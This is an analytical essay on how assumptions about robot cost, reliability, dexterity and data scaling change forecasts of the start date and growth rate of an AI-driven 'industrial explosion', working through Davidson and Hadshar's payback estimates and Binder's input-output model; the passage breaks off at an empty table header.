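# How robot cost and capability assumptions change forecasts of an industrial explosion

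## Start dates, growth rates and the robot assumptions behind them

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid growth in physical output that would begin once machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. Robots would run mines, power plants and factories, and some of those factories would make more robots, which would build and run more factories. Physical output in the United States now takes a few decades to double. Most researchers who have modelled a fully automated economy estimate that its output would double in a year or two.

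Davidson and Hadshar introduced the name "industrial explosion" in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that compares the process with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. They expect an industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly. A developer who has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, while a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to make millions of robots.

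Davidson and Hadshar picture a large set of machines in many factories that make parts for one another and can together reproduce the whole set, so no single robot has to copy itself. Before that point, they expect AI to direct human workers by watching through cameras and giving advice, raising physical output perhaps tenfold. That gain comes only once, because human bodies can only work so efficiently.

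### Why human labour limits growth

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that extra factories are of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them, and "you cannot manufacture new workers." Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

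Economists have a standard way to put this. Capital (machines, buildings, infrastructure) accumulates as output grows, labour does not, and the scarcer of the two holds output back. Growth in rich countries has come from technology that makes each worker more productive, at about 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, then ask what happens if machines become perfect substitutes for workers. Output is then

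Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, B what a worker produces and A, in their words, "how many machines a machine can build per year". If people reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA − d. The number of workers no longer appears in it.

Automation alone does not guarantee an explosion, though. With A = 1, s = 0.6 and d = 0.1, the stock grows at 0.5 per year. Lowering A to 0.2 cuts growth to 0.02 per year, roughly the pace of an ordinary economy. Growth therefore depends heavily on how much a machine can make and how long it lasts.

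The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, doubt that explosive growth is near but accept the mechanism. They note that an undergraduate growth model produces an explosion once capital replaces labour. They object that several further conditions must all hold, starting with fast automation across the whole economy, and consider growth of 4–5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is for GDP, whereas Binder forecasts physical output and declines to convert it to GDP because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. This difference in measures probably explains some of the gap between the two positions.

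### Growth rate, doubling time and payback time

Growth rates in this literature are usually continuous. At a rate of g per year, output multiplies by e^g in a year and doubles in 0.69/g years. Binder's central figure, from the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), is 0.79 per year. Since e^0.79 is about 2.2, output grows by about 120% in a year, not 79%, and doubles in 0.88 years, or about 10.5 months. The distinction hardly matters at ordinary rates, where 0.02 per year is 2.02% growth.

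Payback time is the time a machine takes to produce value equal to its own cost. A $30,000 robot that did work worth $30 an hour, day and night, would produce about $263,000 of value a year and pay for itself in about six weeks.

An economy full of such robots would still need ten months to double because robots are only a small part of what has to double. The machine tools, buildings, steelworks and power stations must double too, and they pay back far more slowly. The payback time for a robot alone is therefore a poor estimate of the economy's doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar start one of their estimates from a payback time of about five months, then lengthen it to allow for new factories.

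### Three waits before the start date

The start date is when robot-driven production begins to grow by reinvesting its own output. Before then, AI must become able to direct physical work, robot bodies and their control must become good enough to carry it out, and manufacturers must build enough robots to matter.

For Binder, the wait for AI is the wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system able to do essentially all work that a human can do remotely. He argues that such a system could also learn to operate machinery, since people already fly drones and perform surgery from a distance. He does not try to predict when AGI will arrive. It might come in 2030 or in 2050, and he calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with that gap.

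Knowing that a bolt needs tightening is different from moving a wrist and fingers to tighten it, so robot bodies and control are a separate question. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but the same kind of model completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when it supervised a controller that had already been trained separately.

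How long this wait lasts after capable AI arrives is disputed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate whether today's humanoid robots are of little use because of their AI or their hardware. Cotra leans towards the AI, in which case better AI would quickly make existing hardware useful. Lee thinks the robots' hands and energy efficiency fall well short and that repairs cost far too much. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found robots picking varied goods commercially in warehouses, while most assembly work remained in the laboratory. Either weak AI or weak hardware could explain the lack of progress in assembly, so the evidence so far is consistent with both views.

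Lee then allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's simulated economy has tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation. His planner can redirect the whole economy towards machinery from the first day, which explains much of the gap between the two forecasts.

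The waits for adequate AI, better robot designs and new factories can overlap, so the total delay can be shorter than their sum. Companies are already building robots for which no adequate AI exists. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that engineers could keep improving robot designs while factories are being built, so imperfect bodies would add little delay.

Hardly any published model covers all three waits. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, assume a leap in capabilities and estimate how many robots ordinary, human-run factories could then make. They mostly set aside the effect of robots building robots. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from robots that can do many human jobs and estimates what they would cost and how long mass production would take. Cotra and Lee date the whole sequence, but they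 rely on personal judgement and use a later milestone, AI that could sustain and expand itself with no humans at all.

| Work | AI to direct the work | Bodies and control | Enough robots | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Assumption | Assumption | Brief remark | Estimate |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 1 | Assumption | Assumption | – | Estimate |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 2 | Assumption | Assumption | Estimate | Estimate |
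| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 5 | Assumption | Argument that it is short | Result of part 2 | – |
| Denain and Rivière | Assumption | Assumption | Estimate | – |
| Todd | Assumption | Assumption | Estimate | – |
| Cotra and Lee | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | – |

A doubling time in the right-hand column therefore gives the speed of growth if the conditions in the earlier columns are met, but not the date when they will be met. Surveys can also produce conditional forecasts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario in which, by 2030, robots outperform humans in any home and do every task in autonomous factories. They gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to reality, and their median forecast for GDP growth under it was 3.5% a year. Even people who assume the same robot capabilities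 can therefore disagree enormously about the growth that would result.

### Four assumptions about robots

Dexterity is the ability to grasp, move and fit objects, including soft, small or hidden ones. It mainly affects how long it will take to develop adequate robot bodies and control, but a model can also treat it as a limit on how far production can grow. Binder reasons that if humans must still do one task in twenty, production could expand twentyfold before it needed more workers. How much dexterity robots need is also debatable. Lee, the more sceptical of the two, grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if engineers redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

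Unit cost, the cost of making one robot body, directly affects the growth rate because an economy that must spend more on each robot has less left for everything else. It can also change the start date. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms begin to build robots only when capital per worker passes a threshold proportional to the cost of a robot. If capital per worker grows at 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, so doubling the cost of a robot would delay the start by 35 years, all else equal. This is an extreme case because real robot prices are falling much faster than 2% a year, but a growth model that begins at full automation leaves out the effect on the start date entirely.

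Reliability covers how often a robot completes a task without help and how long it runs before it needs repair. Lee describes a robot that goes back to the factory every week because its elbow motor has worn down. Nobody could run such a robot at a profit, however skilful it was. In the growth equation above, poor reliability lowers A through lost working hours and also raises d. In the earlier example, raising d from 0.1 to 0.4, which roughly corresponds to cutting working life from ten years to two and a half, reduces the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.2.

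The time it takes to turn a laboratory demonstration into a product can also delay the start date. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who devised a set of test tasks for humanoids, told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He still expected it to take a long time to get from a laboratory video to a product. Waymo had driverless cars on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

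Data scaling describes how quickly a robot's errors fall as its training data grows. Researchers often model it as a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by the same percentage. Small differences in that percentage greatly change how much data a robot needs. Suppose a robot fails one time in ten and has to fail only one time in a thousand. It needs about 1.6 million times as much data if each doubling cuts errors by a hypothetical 20%, but only about 7,700 times as much if the cut is 30%. Data scaling can therefore move the start date by years, yet none of the growth models above includes it, because they begin after robots have become reliable enough.

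### Sensitivity, and the difference between date and speed

Sensitivity is how far a forecast moves when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed. In a made-up forecast, AI able to direct physical work arrives in 2032 and good enough robot bodies arrive in 2034. Manufacturers then need three years to build ten million robots, which puts the start date in 2037. The stock doubles every year after that, reaching 640 million in 2043.

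If the robot bodies arrive two years late, the start date slips from 2037 to 2039 and the stock reaches 640 million in 2045 instead of 2043, but first-year growth is still 100%. If the bodies arrive on time but more expensive robots stretch the doubling time to 18 months, the start date stays at 2037, first-year growth drops to 59%, and the stock does not reach 640 million until 2046. A late start delays every later milestone by the same two years, whereas a slower doubling time adds another six months of delay with each doubling.

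In a simplified version of Binder's transition model, outside investors seed the automated sector with a share of GDP. Cutting that share from 13% to 0.1% delays the first doubling of total output from about five years to about twelve but does not change the long-run growth rate. Raising the cost of robot bodies and computing tenfold lowers that rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year.

How much one assumption changes a forecast also depends on the other assumptions. In the made-up forecast, if robot bodies arrived in 2032 instead of 2034, the start date would be two years earlier. If they arrived in 2029, it would be no earlier than that, because the AI to direct them would not exist until 2032. Someone who expects AGI late should therefore care less about robot hardware than someone who expects it soon.

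Forecasts can also appear to disagree about growth when they mainly disagree about dates. The essay *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects much faster growth than the economist Charles Jones's model yields. It accepts the model and attributes nearly all of the disagreement to one input, the date when general-purpose robots become as good as a typical human worker. The essay puts that date around the end of this decade, while Jones's slow calibration puts it in the 2040s or later.

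## Davidson and Hadshar: how long a robot takes to pay for itself

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of growth after the start date by asking how long the stock of robots and other machines would take to double. They assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, that this AI labour is cheap and abundant, and that physical technology is otherwise no better than today's. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

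Davidson and Hadshar make one estimate from US manufacturing as a whole and another from a single humanoid robot, and both are about a year. They describe their note as rough and are not very confident in its methods.

### Doubling everything in a factory

Buildings and machine tools must double along with the robots, so Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of the capital in US factories with the value those factories add in a year, meaning their sales minus the materials and services they buy. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year, all in the form of new equipment, could pay for a second factory in one year. If it added only $0.5 billion a year, paying for the second factory would take two years.

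Forethought's 2022 figures of $2.6 billion for value added and $5.4 billion for capital should both be in trillions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put manufacturing value added that year at $2.668 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for the sector. It put the sector's fixed assets at $5.464 trillion, as reproduced in *United States NIPA 2023* by the data company CEIC. The error doesn't affect the doubling time, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures and is still about two years. The note's summary table also inverts both of its formulas, since the doubling time is capital divided by value added.

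Davidson and Hadshar start with a doubling time of two years and adjust it in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen it. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. If robots were just as expensive, only half the value added would be left to invest, and doubling would take four years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to cost less than that, and they expect running factories day and night to more than make up the difference. The gain from running day and night would be smaller in steelworks and chemical plants, many of which already do so.

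Davidson and Hadshar then divide the two years by two to four, because AI would manage factories better than people do, and get "roughly 1 year or less". The size of this reduction is a judgement. Their figures for better workers and better firms multiply to six, which they cut to two to four because building new factories quickly is hard.

The official data offer another way to reach a doubling time of about a year. A third of the $5.464 trillion is intellectual property, according to NIST (2024), the US standards institute. A second factory can use the same designs and software as the first, so only about $3.6 trillion of buildings and equipment has to double. That lowers the ratio to 1.4 years. If new machines also started operating as soon as they were finished, the stock would grow at about 0.73 a year. Subtracting about 0.05 for wear leaves a doubling time of almost exactly one year,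 even without better management. Construction delays and the cost of robot labour would lengthen it.

A bigger weakness is that most American factories do not make the things needed to build more factories. In 2022, chemical producers held 27% of manufacturing's fixed assets and machinery makers held only 6%, according to CEIC. The estimate also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder, who had helped bring this method to Davidson and Hadshar's attention, later replaced the single ratio with tables of what each industry buys from every other.

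The price of a robot appears nowhere in this estimate.

### A robot that pays for itself in five months

For the other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots "drop from the sky tomorrow", able to do any physical task a person can. A manual labourer in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works day and night, which triples the value of its work, and the AI directing it is as good as a very productive worker, which doubles the value again, to $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce, and at $100,000 the robot pays for itself in five months.

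The tripling for longer hours is fairly cautious. Three times a 40-hour week is 120 hours, which leaves 48 hours a week for charging and repairs. The doubling for skill looks generous. It comes from a study in which workers one standard deviation above the median were twice as productive, but Davidson and Hadshar also cite studies of mostly manual jobs in which even workers three standard deviations above the mean produced only 1.6 to 1.9 times the average.

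Payback time is proportional to the robot's cost and inversely proportional to the value of its work:

| Cost of robot | $40,000 of work a year (one shift, average worker) | $120,000 (day and night) | $240,000 (day and night, twice as productive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 9 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| $100,000 | 30 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| $150,000 | 45 months | 15 months | 7.5 months |

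A robot that works at half speed takes as long to pay for itself as one that costs twice as much, so measured robot speed matters as much as price. The assumptions about hours and skill change the payback time by a factor of six, slightly more than the full range of robot prices does.

### Why new factories weaken the effect of robot price

Davidson and Hadshar do not accept five months as a doubling time, because the $100,000 price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes the robot. The manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. Once robots are multiplying, the factories have to multiply at the same pace, and the robots' earnings have to cover their cost within a single doubling. With a ten-year spread, this makes the factory part of the cost ten times larger for a one-year doubling and five times larger for a two-year doubling.

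Davidson and Hadshar conclude that two years is about slow enough. In that time a robot does $480,000 of work, 4.8 times its price (the Forethought note puts the increase over five months at six times). Factory costs are five times higher, so the extra work and the higher costs roughly balance.

Their comparison can be turned into a formula. Suppose, as they in effect do, that the whole price C consists of factory costs spread over ten years. With V the value of a robot's work per year and T the doubling time in years, the two sides balance when

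VT = C × 10/T, so T = √(10C/V)

Because of the square root, quadrupling a robot's price only doubles the doubling time. The stock doubles in 1.1 years at $30,000 per robot, 2 years at $100,000 and 2.5 years at $150,000. These estimates are high because part of the price is materials, which do not become more expensive in this way. If factories made up only a fifth of the price, the stock would double in about 1.1 years at $100,000 per robot.

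A new factory takes one to two years to build today. A five-month doubling would require building new ones within weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar call a fiftyfold speed-up. They expect building that fast to add very large costs, and they doubt it is possible without better technology. Cheaper robots would not remove this limit unless they also built faster.

Together these two costs raise Davidson and Hadshar's estimate to between one and two years. They then bring it back to a year or less by assuming that half of a robot's cost today is for human thinking, which AI would do almost for free. They trust this whole calculation less than the one based on manufacturing.

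Manufacturing data confirm that robot price has a weak effect. According to the *Annual Report on the U.S. Manufacturing Economy* (Thomas, 2026), about 15.1 million people work in US manufacturing. Dividing the sector's buildings and equipment by that number gives roughly $240,000 per worker. Suppose one robot replaces each worker and output stays the same. The last column of the next table divides the cost of the robots, buildings and equipment by the sector's value added in 2022.

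| Cost of robot | Payback of the robot alone | Doubling time with new factories | Years of value added to replace robots, buildings and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1.5 months | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| $100,000 | 5 months | 2.0 years | 1.9 years |
| $150,000 | 7.5 months | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |

From the top row to the bottom, a robot's price and payback time both rise fivefold, while the figure in the last column rises by less than half. Even if robots were free, there would still be 1.4 years' worth of buildings and equipment to replace.

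Growth could be faster at first, because companies could convert existing factories to making robots before building new ones, and people would still be helping. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. But each of those industries was a small part of the economy and could draw workers and materials from the rest of it. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text, but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

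### When robots wear out before they pay back

Neither Forethought estimate accounts for robots wearing out. This hardly matters if each robot does $240,000 of work a year, but if robots are slow or fragile, it determines whether their number can grow at all.

Suppose each robot costs C, does work worth V a year and breaks down for good after L years. The owners spend everything the robots earn on new robots, and the stock grows steadily at a rate g. Because the stock was smaller in the past, for every robot built now there were only e^(−gt) built t years ago. Adding up the earnings of all the robots less than L years old, and setting the total equal to the cost of the new ones, gives

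C = V(1 − e^(−gL))/g

As g approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches VL, the total a robot earns in its lifetime. If VL is less than C, a robot wears out before it pays for itself, so the robots cannot replace themselves and the stock shrinks.

For a robot that costs $100,000, the growth rates per year are:

| Work per year | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
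| $30,000 | no growth | no growth | 0.28 |
| $60,000 | no growth | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| $120,000 | 0.38 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| $240,000 | 2.11 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

At $240,000 a year, whether a robot lasts one year or ten makes little difference to growth. At $60,000, robots that last one year give no growth, while robots that last ten give a doubling time of 14 months. Reliability therefore matters most for the first usable robots and much less once robots are good.

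The rates are upper limits because they leave out the factories, and V must be what remains after paying for energy, materials and repairs. But a robot that fails this test would also fail a stricter one. The growth rate in the formula is also the return an investor would earn on the robot, so a company that borrowed to buy robots would need VL to exceed C by enough to cover the interest.

The start date therefore depends on cost, speed and lifetime together, and an improvement in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose an early robot costs $100,000, works day and night at a quarter of human speed, so that it does $30,000 of work a year, and wears out after one year. Its cost has to fall to $30,000 before the stock of robots can grow. Forethought cites Goldman Sachs for a recent fall in robot costs of 40% a year, compared with an earlier forecast of 15–20%. The robot's cost would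 reach $30,000 in 2.4 years if it fell 40% a year, and in 7.4 years if it fell 15% a year.

If the robot lasted two years instead of one, its cost would only have to fall to $60,000, which would take one year at the faster rate and about three at the slower. If it also worked at half human speed, it would pay for itself at $100,000, with no fall in cost. The start date in this example moves by as much as seven years, but the estimate of how fast a fully automated economy would double stays the same.

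### How quickly growth would speed up

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same output buys twice as many of them and their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar estimated how many times the stock would have to double before that happened. They found no trustworthy cost data for robots, so they used figures from other sectors. To halve their costs, hardware industries had to double production between 1 and 2.5 times, energy industries between 2 and 10 times, and the economy as a whole 3 times. For robots, the investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of one doubling but does not provide its raw data.

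The comparison is loose because the figure for the whole economy comes from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who counted research spending instead of units produced. Davidson and Hadshar defend using it by arguing that research on robots would probably grow in step with the number of robots. They settle on one to five doublings of the robot stock to halve unit cost, which means that cost falls by between 50% and 13% with each doubling.

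Over most of that range, learning raises first-year growth only slightly. Suppose the stock would double in a year without learning, and the growth rate rises smoothly as robots accumulate. If the growth rate doubles with every five doublings of the stock, the stock grows by 111% in the first year instead of 100%. If it doubles with every three, the stock grows by 120%. With ARK's single doubling, at the fast end of the range, the stock grows by 226%.

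The learning curve affects growth more over time. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the robot stock, the first doubling of the stock takes 10.7 months, the second 8.5 and the tenth about six weeks. An error in the learning curve would therefore distort a ten-year forecast far more than an estimate of first-year growth. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can multiply that fast and rats can double in about six weeks. They also warn that factories and infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

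Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that these curves describe how fast people learn. He argued that a superintelligent AI would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience, so costs should halve after fewer doublings. He guessed that Davidson and Hadshar expected events to unfold two to four times more slowly than in *AI 2027*. On Luisa Rodriguez's podcast, he predicted that superintelligent systems would pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy in months.

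Davidson and Hadshar's side answered that an AI might learn, say, ten times as much as people would from each robot it made, but that this would be a one-off gain. Doubling times would drop suddenly and then shorten along the same curve as before. If people would have reached one-month doublings with 100 billion robots, AI would reach them with 10 billion. The curve would be steeper only if the AI's advantage over people kept widening as production grew, and they saw no reason why it should.

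Kokotajlo replied that it often does widen. Modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. The other side conceded that a steeper curve was possible. There is no data yet to settle the question, because no superintelligent AI has run a factory.

Even the one-off version would shorten the first doubling from nearly eleven months to about seven, assuming a tenfold gain in learning from each new robot and three doublings of experience for each doubling of the growth rate. That is a larger change than ordinary learning makes. The calculation still assumes that factories and power stations get cheaper along with the robots, an assumption that already worried Davidson and Hadshar.

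### AI-directed human labour

The earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, would need no new robots. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and the AI would also use the data to reorganise whole factories.

Forethought's estimate of a tenfold rise in output comes from multiplying three gains. Bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best would double output, running firms as well as the best-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. The product is twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. The studies they cite put the best workers at 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, and firms two standard deviations above the average at 1.7 to 3.7 times.

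Multiplying these gains together is optimistic. A good worker may be productive partly because the firm is well run, in which case the first two gains overlap. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that some of a firm's productivity comes from its equipment, which advice cannot improve, and they expect rules and people's reluctance to adapt to slow the change. Thomas's figures imply that doubling the manufacturing workforce would take about a tenth of everyone employed elsewhere. Finding that many workers looks possible, but giving them machines to work with would be harder, unless they ran existing ones at night.

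Still, Davidson and Hadshar think the tenfold rise could happen "within a few years". If it took three years, output would double about every eleven months, as fast as they expect robots to multiply later. If it took five, output would double every year and a half. Someone looking only at production statistics could not tell this stage from an industrial explosion.

The difference is that output would level off after growing tenfold, a little over three doublings, unless robots had taken over. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill still put AI-directed human labour first and self-reproducing machines second.

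If the industrial explosion starts when AI can direct workers, its start date depends almost entirely on AI and how quickly companies adopt it. Suppose AI reaches this stage in 2030 and raises output tenfold by 2034. The explosion then starts in 2030, whatever robots cost. If it instead starts when the robot population can grow by reinvesting its own output, the date might be 2033 with good robots or 2040 with poor ones. With poor robots, the economy would stay ten times larger from 2034 to 2040 but would no longer be growing explosively.

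## Binder's input-output model: growth when robots cost ten times more

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder covers 398 industries at once, including mines and power stations, whereas Forethought used a single ratio for all of US manufacturing. He also adds the cost of replacing the workers in those industries with robots and computers.

### What the tables record

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau still surveys businesses every five years to collect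 data for these tables, and the latest detailed ones cover 2017.

Growth also depends on what each industry owns. Binder adds official figures for about 60 types of buildings and equipment and for how fast they wear out. He also counts roads, water systems and publicly owned power companies, which private firms rely on, raising the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The capital data cover only about 70 groups of industries, so they are coarser than the purchase data. Machine-tool makers therefore get the same ratio of capital to output as other machinery makers, even though toolmaking is central to the calculation.

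### From the tables to a growth rate

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. An invented economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how to find it:

- Making $1 of steel a year uses up $0.20 of steel and takes $1.20 of machines.
- Making $1 of machines a year uses up $0.50 of steel and takes $0.50 of machines.
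- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Making $1 of new machines a year takes $0.50 of steel. To supply that, the steelworks have to make $0.625, because they use a fifth of their output themselves. This takes $0.75 of machines, and the machine factory needs another $0.50, for a total of $1.25. Each dollar of machines therefore makes $0.80 of new ones a year. Subtracting $0.10 for wear leaves growth of 0.7 per year, so the economy doubles in about a year. It can only grow this fast if the two industries are the right size for each other, since machine factories would stand idle without enough steel.

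Nobody could trace every such chain through 398 industries by hand, so Binder uses matrices. Each industry's output goes to other industries, to replacing worn-out capital, to new capital or to consumers:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x lists the output of every industry and c lists what people consume. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, A gives the goods it uses up, D the goods it needs to replace worn-out capital, and B the stock of capital goods it must hold. Setting c to zero and letting every industry grow at the same rate g gives

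(I − A − D)x = gBx, or (I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvalue problem. The solution is a list of outputs that the matrix on the left multiplies by a single number, 1/g, without changing the proportions between industries. A standard result, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, ensures that there is one such solution with positive output everywhere, and its g is the Von Neumann growth rate. In effect Binder is measuring how fast machines can reproduce themselves, which Trammell and Korinek's growth model expresses as A − d.

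If labour were free and factories kept today's hours, the growth rate would be 0.61 per year. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 countries using coarser input-output tables. If we exclude Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. Binder assumes full automation and models the transition to such an economy separately. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

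### Adding robots and computing

Binder then replaces free labour with two new industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres.

A robot body costs $30,000 in Binder's central case. Because it works day and night, it replaces about four full-time workers, who each earn about $70,000 a year, so industries need roughly $0.10 of robot for every dollar of yearly pay for physical labour. Each industry has to own robots in proportion to what it now pays its production workers, and it also pays for the robots' electricity. Binder models the robot industry's purchases as a blend of those made by the machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicle (20%) and electrical equipment (10%) industries. He assumes that robot factories need as much capital as car factories.

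Replacing any worker, whether or not the job is physical, also requires a computer to do the work of the brain. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would match a human brain. On that estimate, an eight-chip server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. That is $0.05 of data-centre capital per dollar of the workers' yearly pay. Industries rent this computing from the data centres.

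The table gives growth rates per year for free labour, for these central costs, and for robots and computing that both cost ten times as much:

| Factory hours | Free labour | Central costs | Ten times central costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's output | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within today's shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
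| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

With round-the-clock factories, the economy doubles in about 10 months if labour is free, 10.5 months if robots cost the central estimate, and 18 months if they cost ten times as much. The central estimate adds little to the doubling time because robot manufacturing takes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy.

### Testing other robot costs

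Binder gives only three points, but a simple approximation fills in the rest. In the economy of steel and machines, making $1 of new machines a year required $1.25 of existing machines. If the same work also requires $0.10 of robots, the total is $1.35. Ignoring wear, this total equals 1/g, where g is the annual growth rate, so 1/g rises linearly with the cost of robots. In Binder's full model, wear and shifts between industries make the relationship somewhat nonlinear.

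Let m be the cost of robots and computing as a multiple of the central case. Drawing the line through the round-the-clock figures for free labour (m = 0) and central costs (m = 1) gives

1/g = 1.176 + 0.089m

At m = 10, this method gives a growth rate of 0.48 per year, close to the 0.46 that Binder computed. Part of the difference comes from rounding in the published rates. Under the other assumptions about factory hours, the method also comes within about 0.03 of his growth rates at ten times the cost. Each increase in robot cost equal to the central estimate lengthens the doubling time by about three weeks.

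Binder raised robot and computing costs together, so his table doesn't show what expensive robots alone would do. His other figures allow a rough split. Data centres sell services worth only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy, but they hold about $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly sales. Expanding that capital at 0.79 per year takes about 1.2% of output, and wear and running costs add to this. Computing therefore holds growth back about as much as robots do. Splitting the 0.089 equally gives

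1/g = 1.176 + 0.045r + 0.045c

where r is the cost multiple for robots and c the multiple for computing. If robots alone cost ten times more, growth falls to about 0.60 per year and the doubling time rises to 14 months.

What matters for r is the price of a robot divided by the work it does. In Binder's central case that is $30,000 for four worker-equivalents, or $7,500 each. As with payback time, halving a robot's speed or working hours has the same effect as doubling its price. With computing at its central cost:

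| Price of robot | Worker-equivalents per robot | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 4 | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| $100,000 | 4 | 0.73 | 11.4 months |
| $100,000 | 2 | 0.66 | 12.7 months |
| $300,000 | 4 | 0.60 | 13.9 months |
| $100,000 | 1 | 0.55 | 15.1 months |
| $300,000 | 1 | 0.33 | 25 months |

Binder puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the $300,000 rows are close to today's prices. He thinks mass production could plausibly bring the cost below $100,000. If so, a robot's speed and working hours matter more than its price. Raising the cost from $30,000 to $100,000 adds about one month to the doubling time, whereas reducing a $100,000 robot's output from four worker-equivalents to one adds almost four months.

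The last row is the least certain. At $70,000 a year, a $300,000 robot that does one person's work takes more than four years to earn back its cost, so its working life would matter a great deal, and the straight line does not account for it.

### Whether a tenfold rise is significant

A table in Binder's August 2026 article shows the growth rate falling by 42%, from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, when robots and chips are ten times more expensive. After five years, the economy would be 10 times its original size instead of 52 times. Binder nonetheless wrote that the added cost would "not impact the growth rate significantly", because robots and chips are such a small part of output.

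The article and the series appear to use the same model. The article mentions 402 industries instead of 398, but both use the 2017 tables, and in the series Binder drops the few categories that do not appear as both an industry and a product. He also writes in the article that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which implies growth of about 0.83 per year if everything were reinvested. At 0.79 the doubling would take 21 months, so the two are nearly the same. Binder's revision of the robot and computing figures in the series lowered growth moderately, but he made it on 9 May, three months before the article came out. The sentence may be left over from the earlier figures.

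The argument from small shares also fails when robots cost ten times more. Robots and computing slow growth by about 7% at central costs, and with a tenfold rise in robot costs the slowdown may no longer be small.

Binder's claim is easier to defend if the question is whether an industrial explosion could happen at all, because an economy that doubles every 18 months is still growing far faster than any in history. The claim is also closer to the truth if only robots cost ten times more, which would slow growth by roughly a quarter.

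### Factory hours, construction delays and energy

Several other assumptions change growth about as much as robot costs do. Each row below changes one assumption from the central case, where growth is 0.79 per year. Binder computed most of the figures, but those for robots alone and for half reinvestment are approximations.

| Change | Growth rate per year | Fall |
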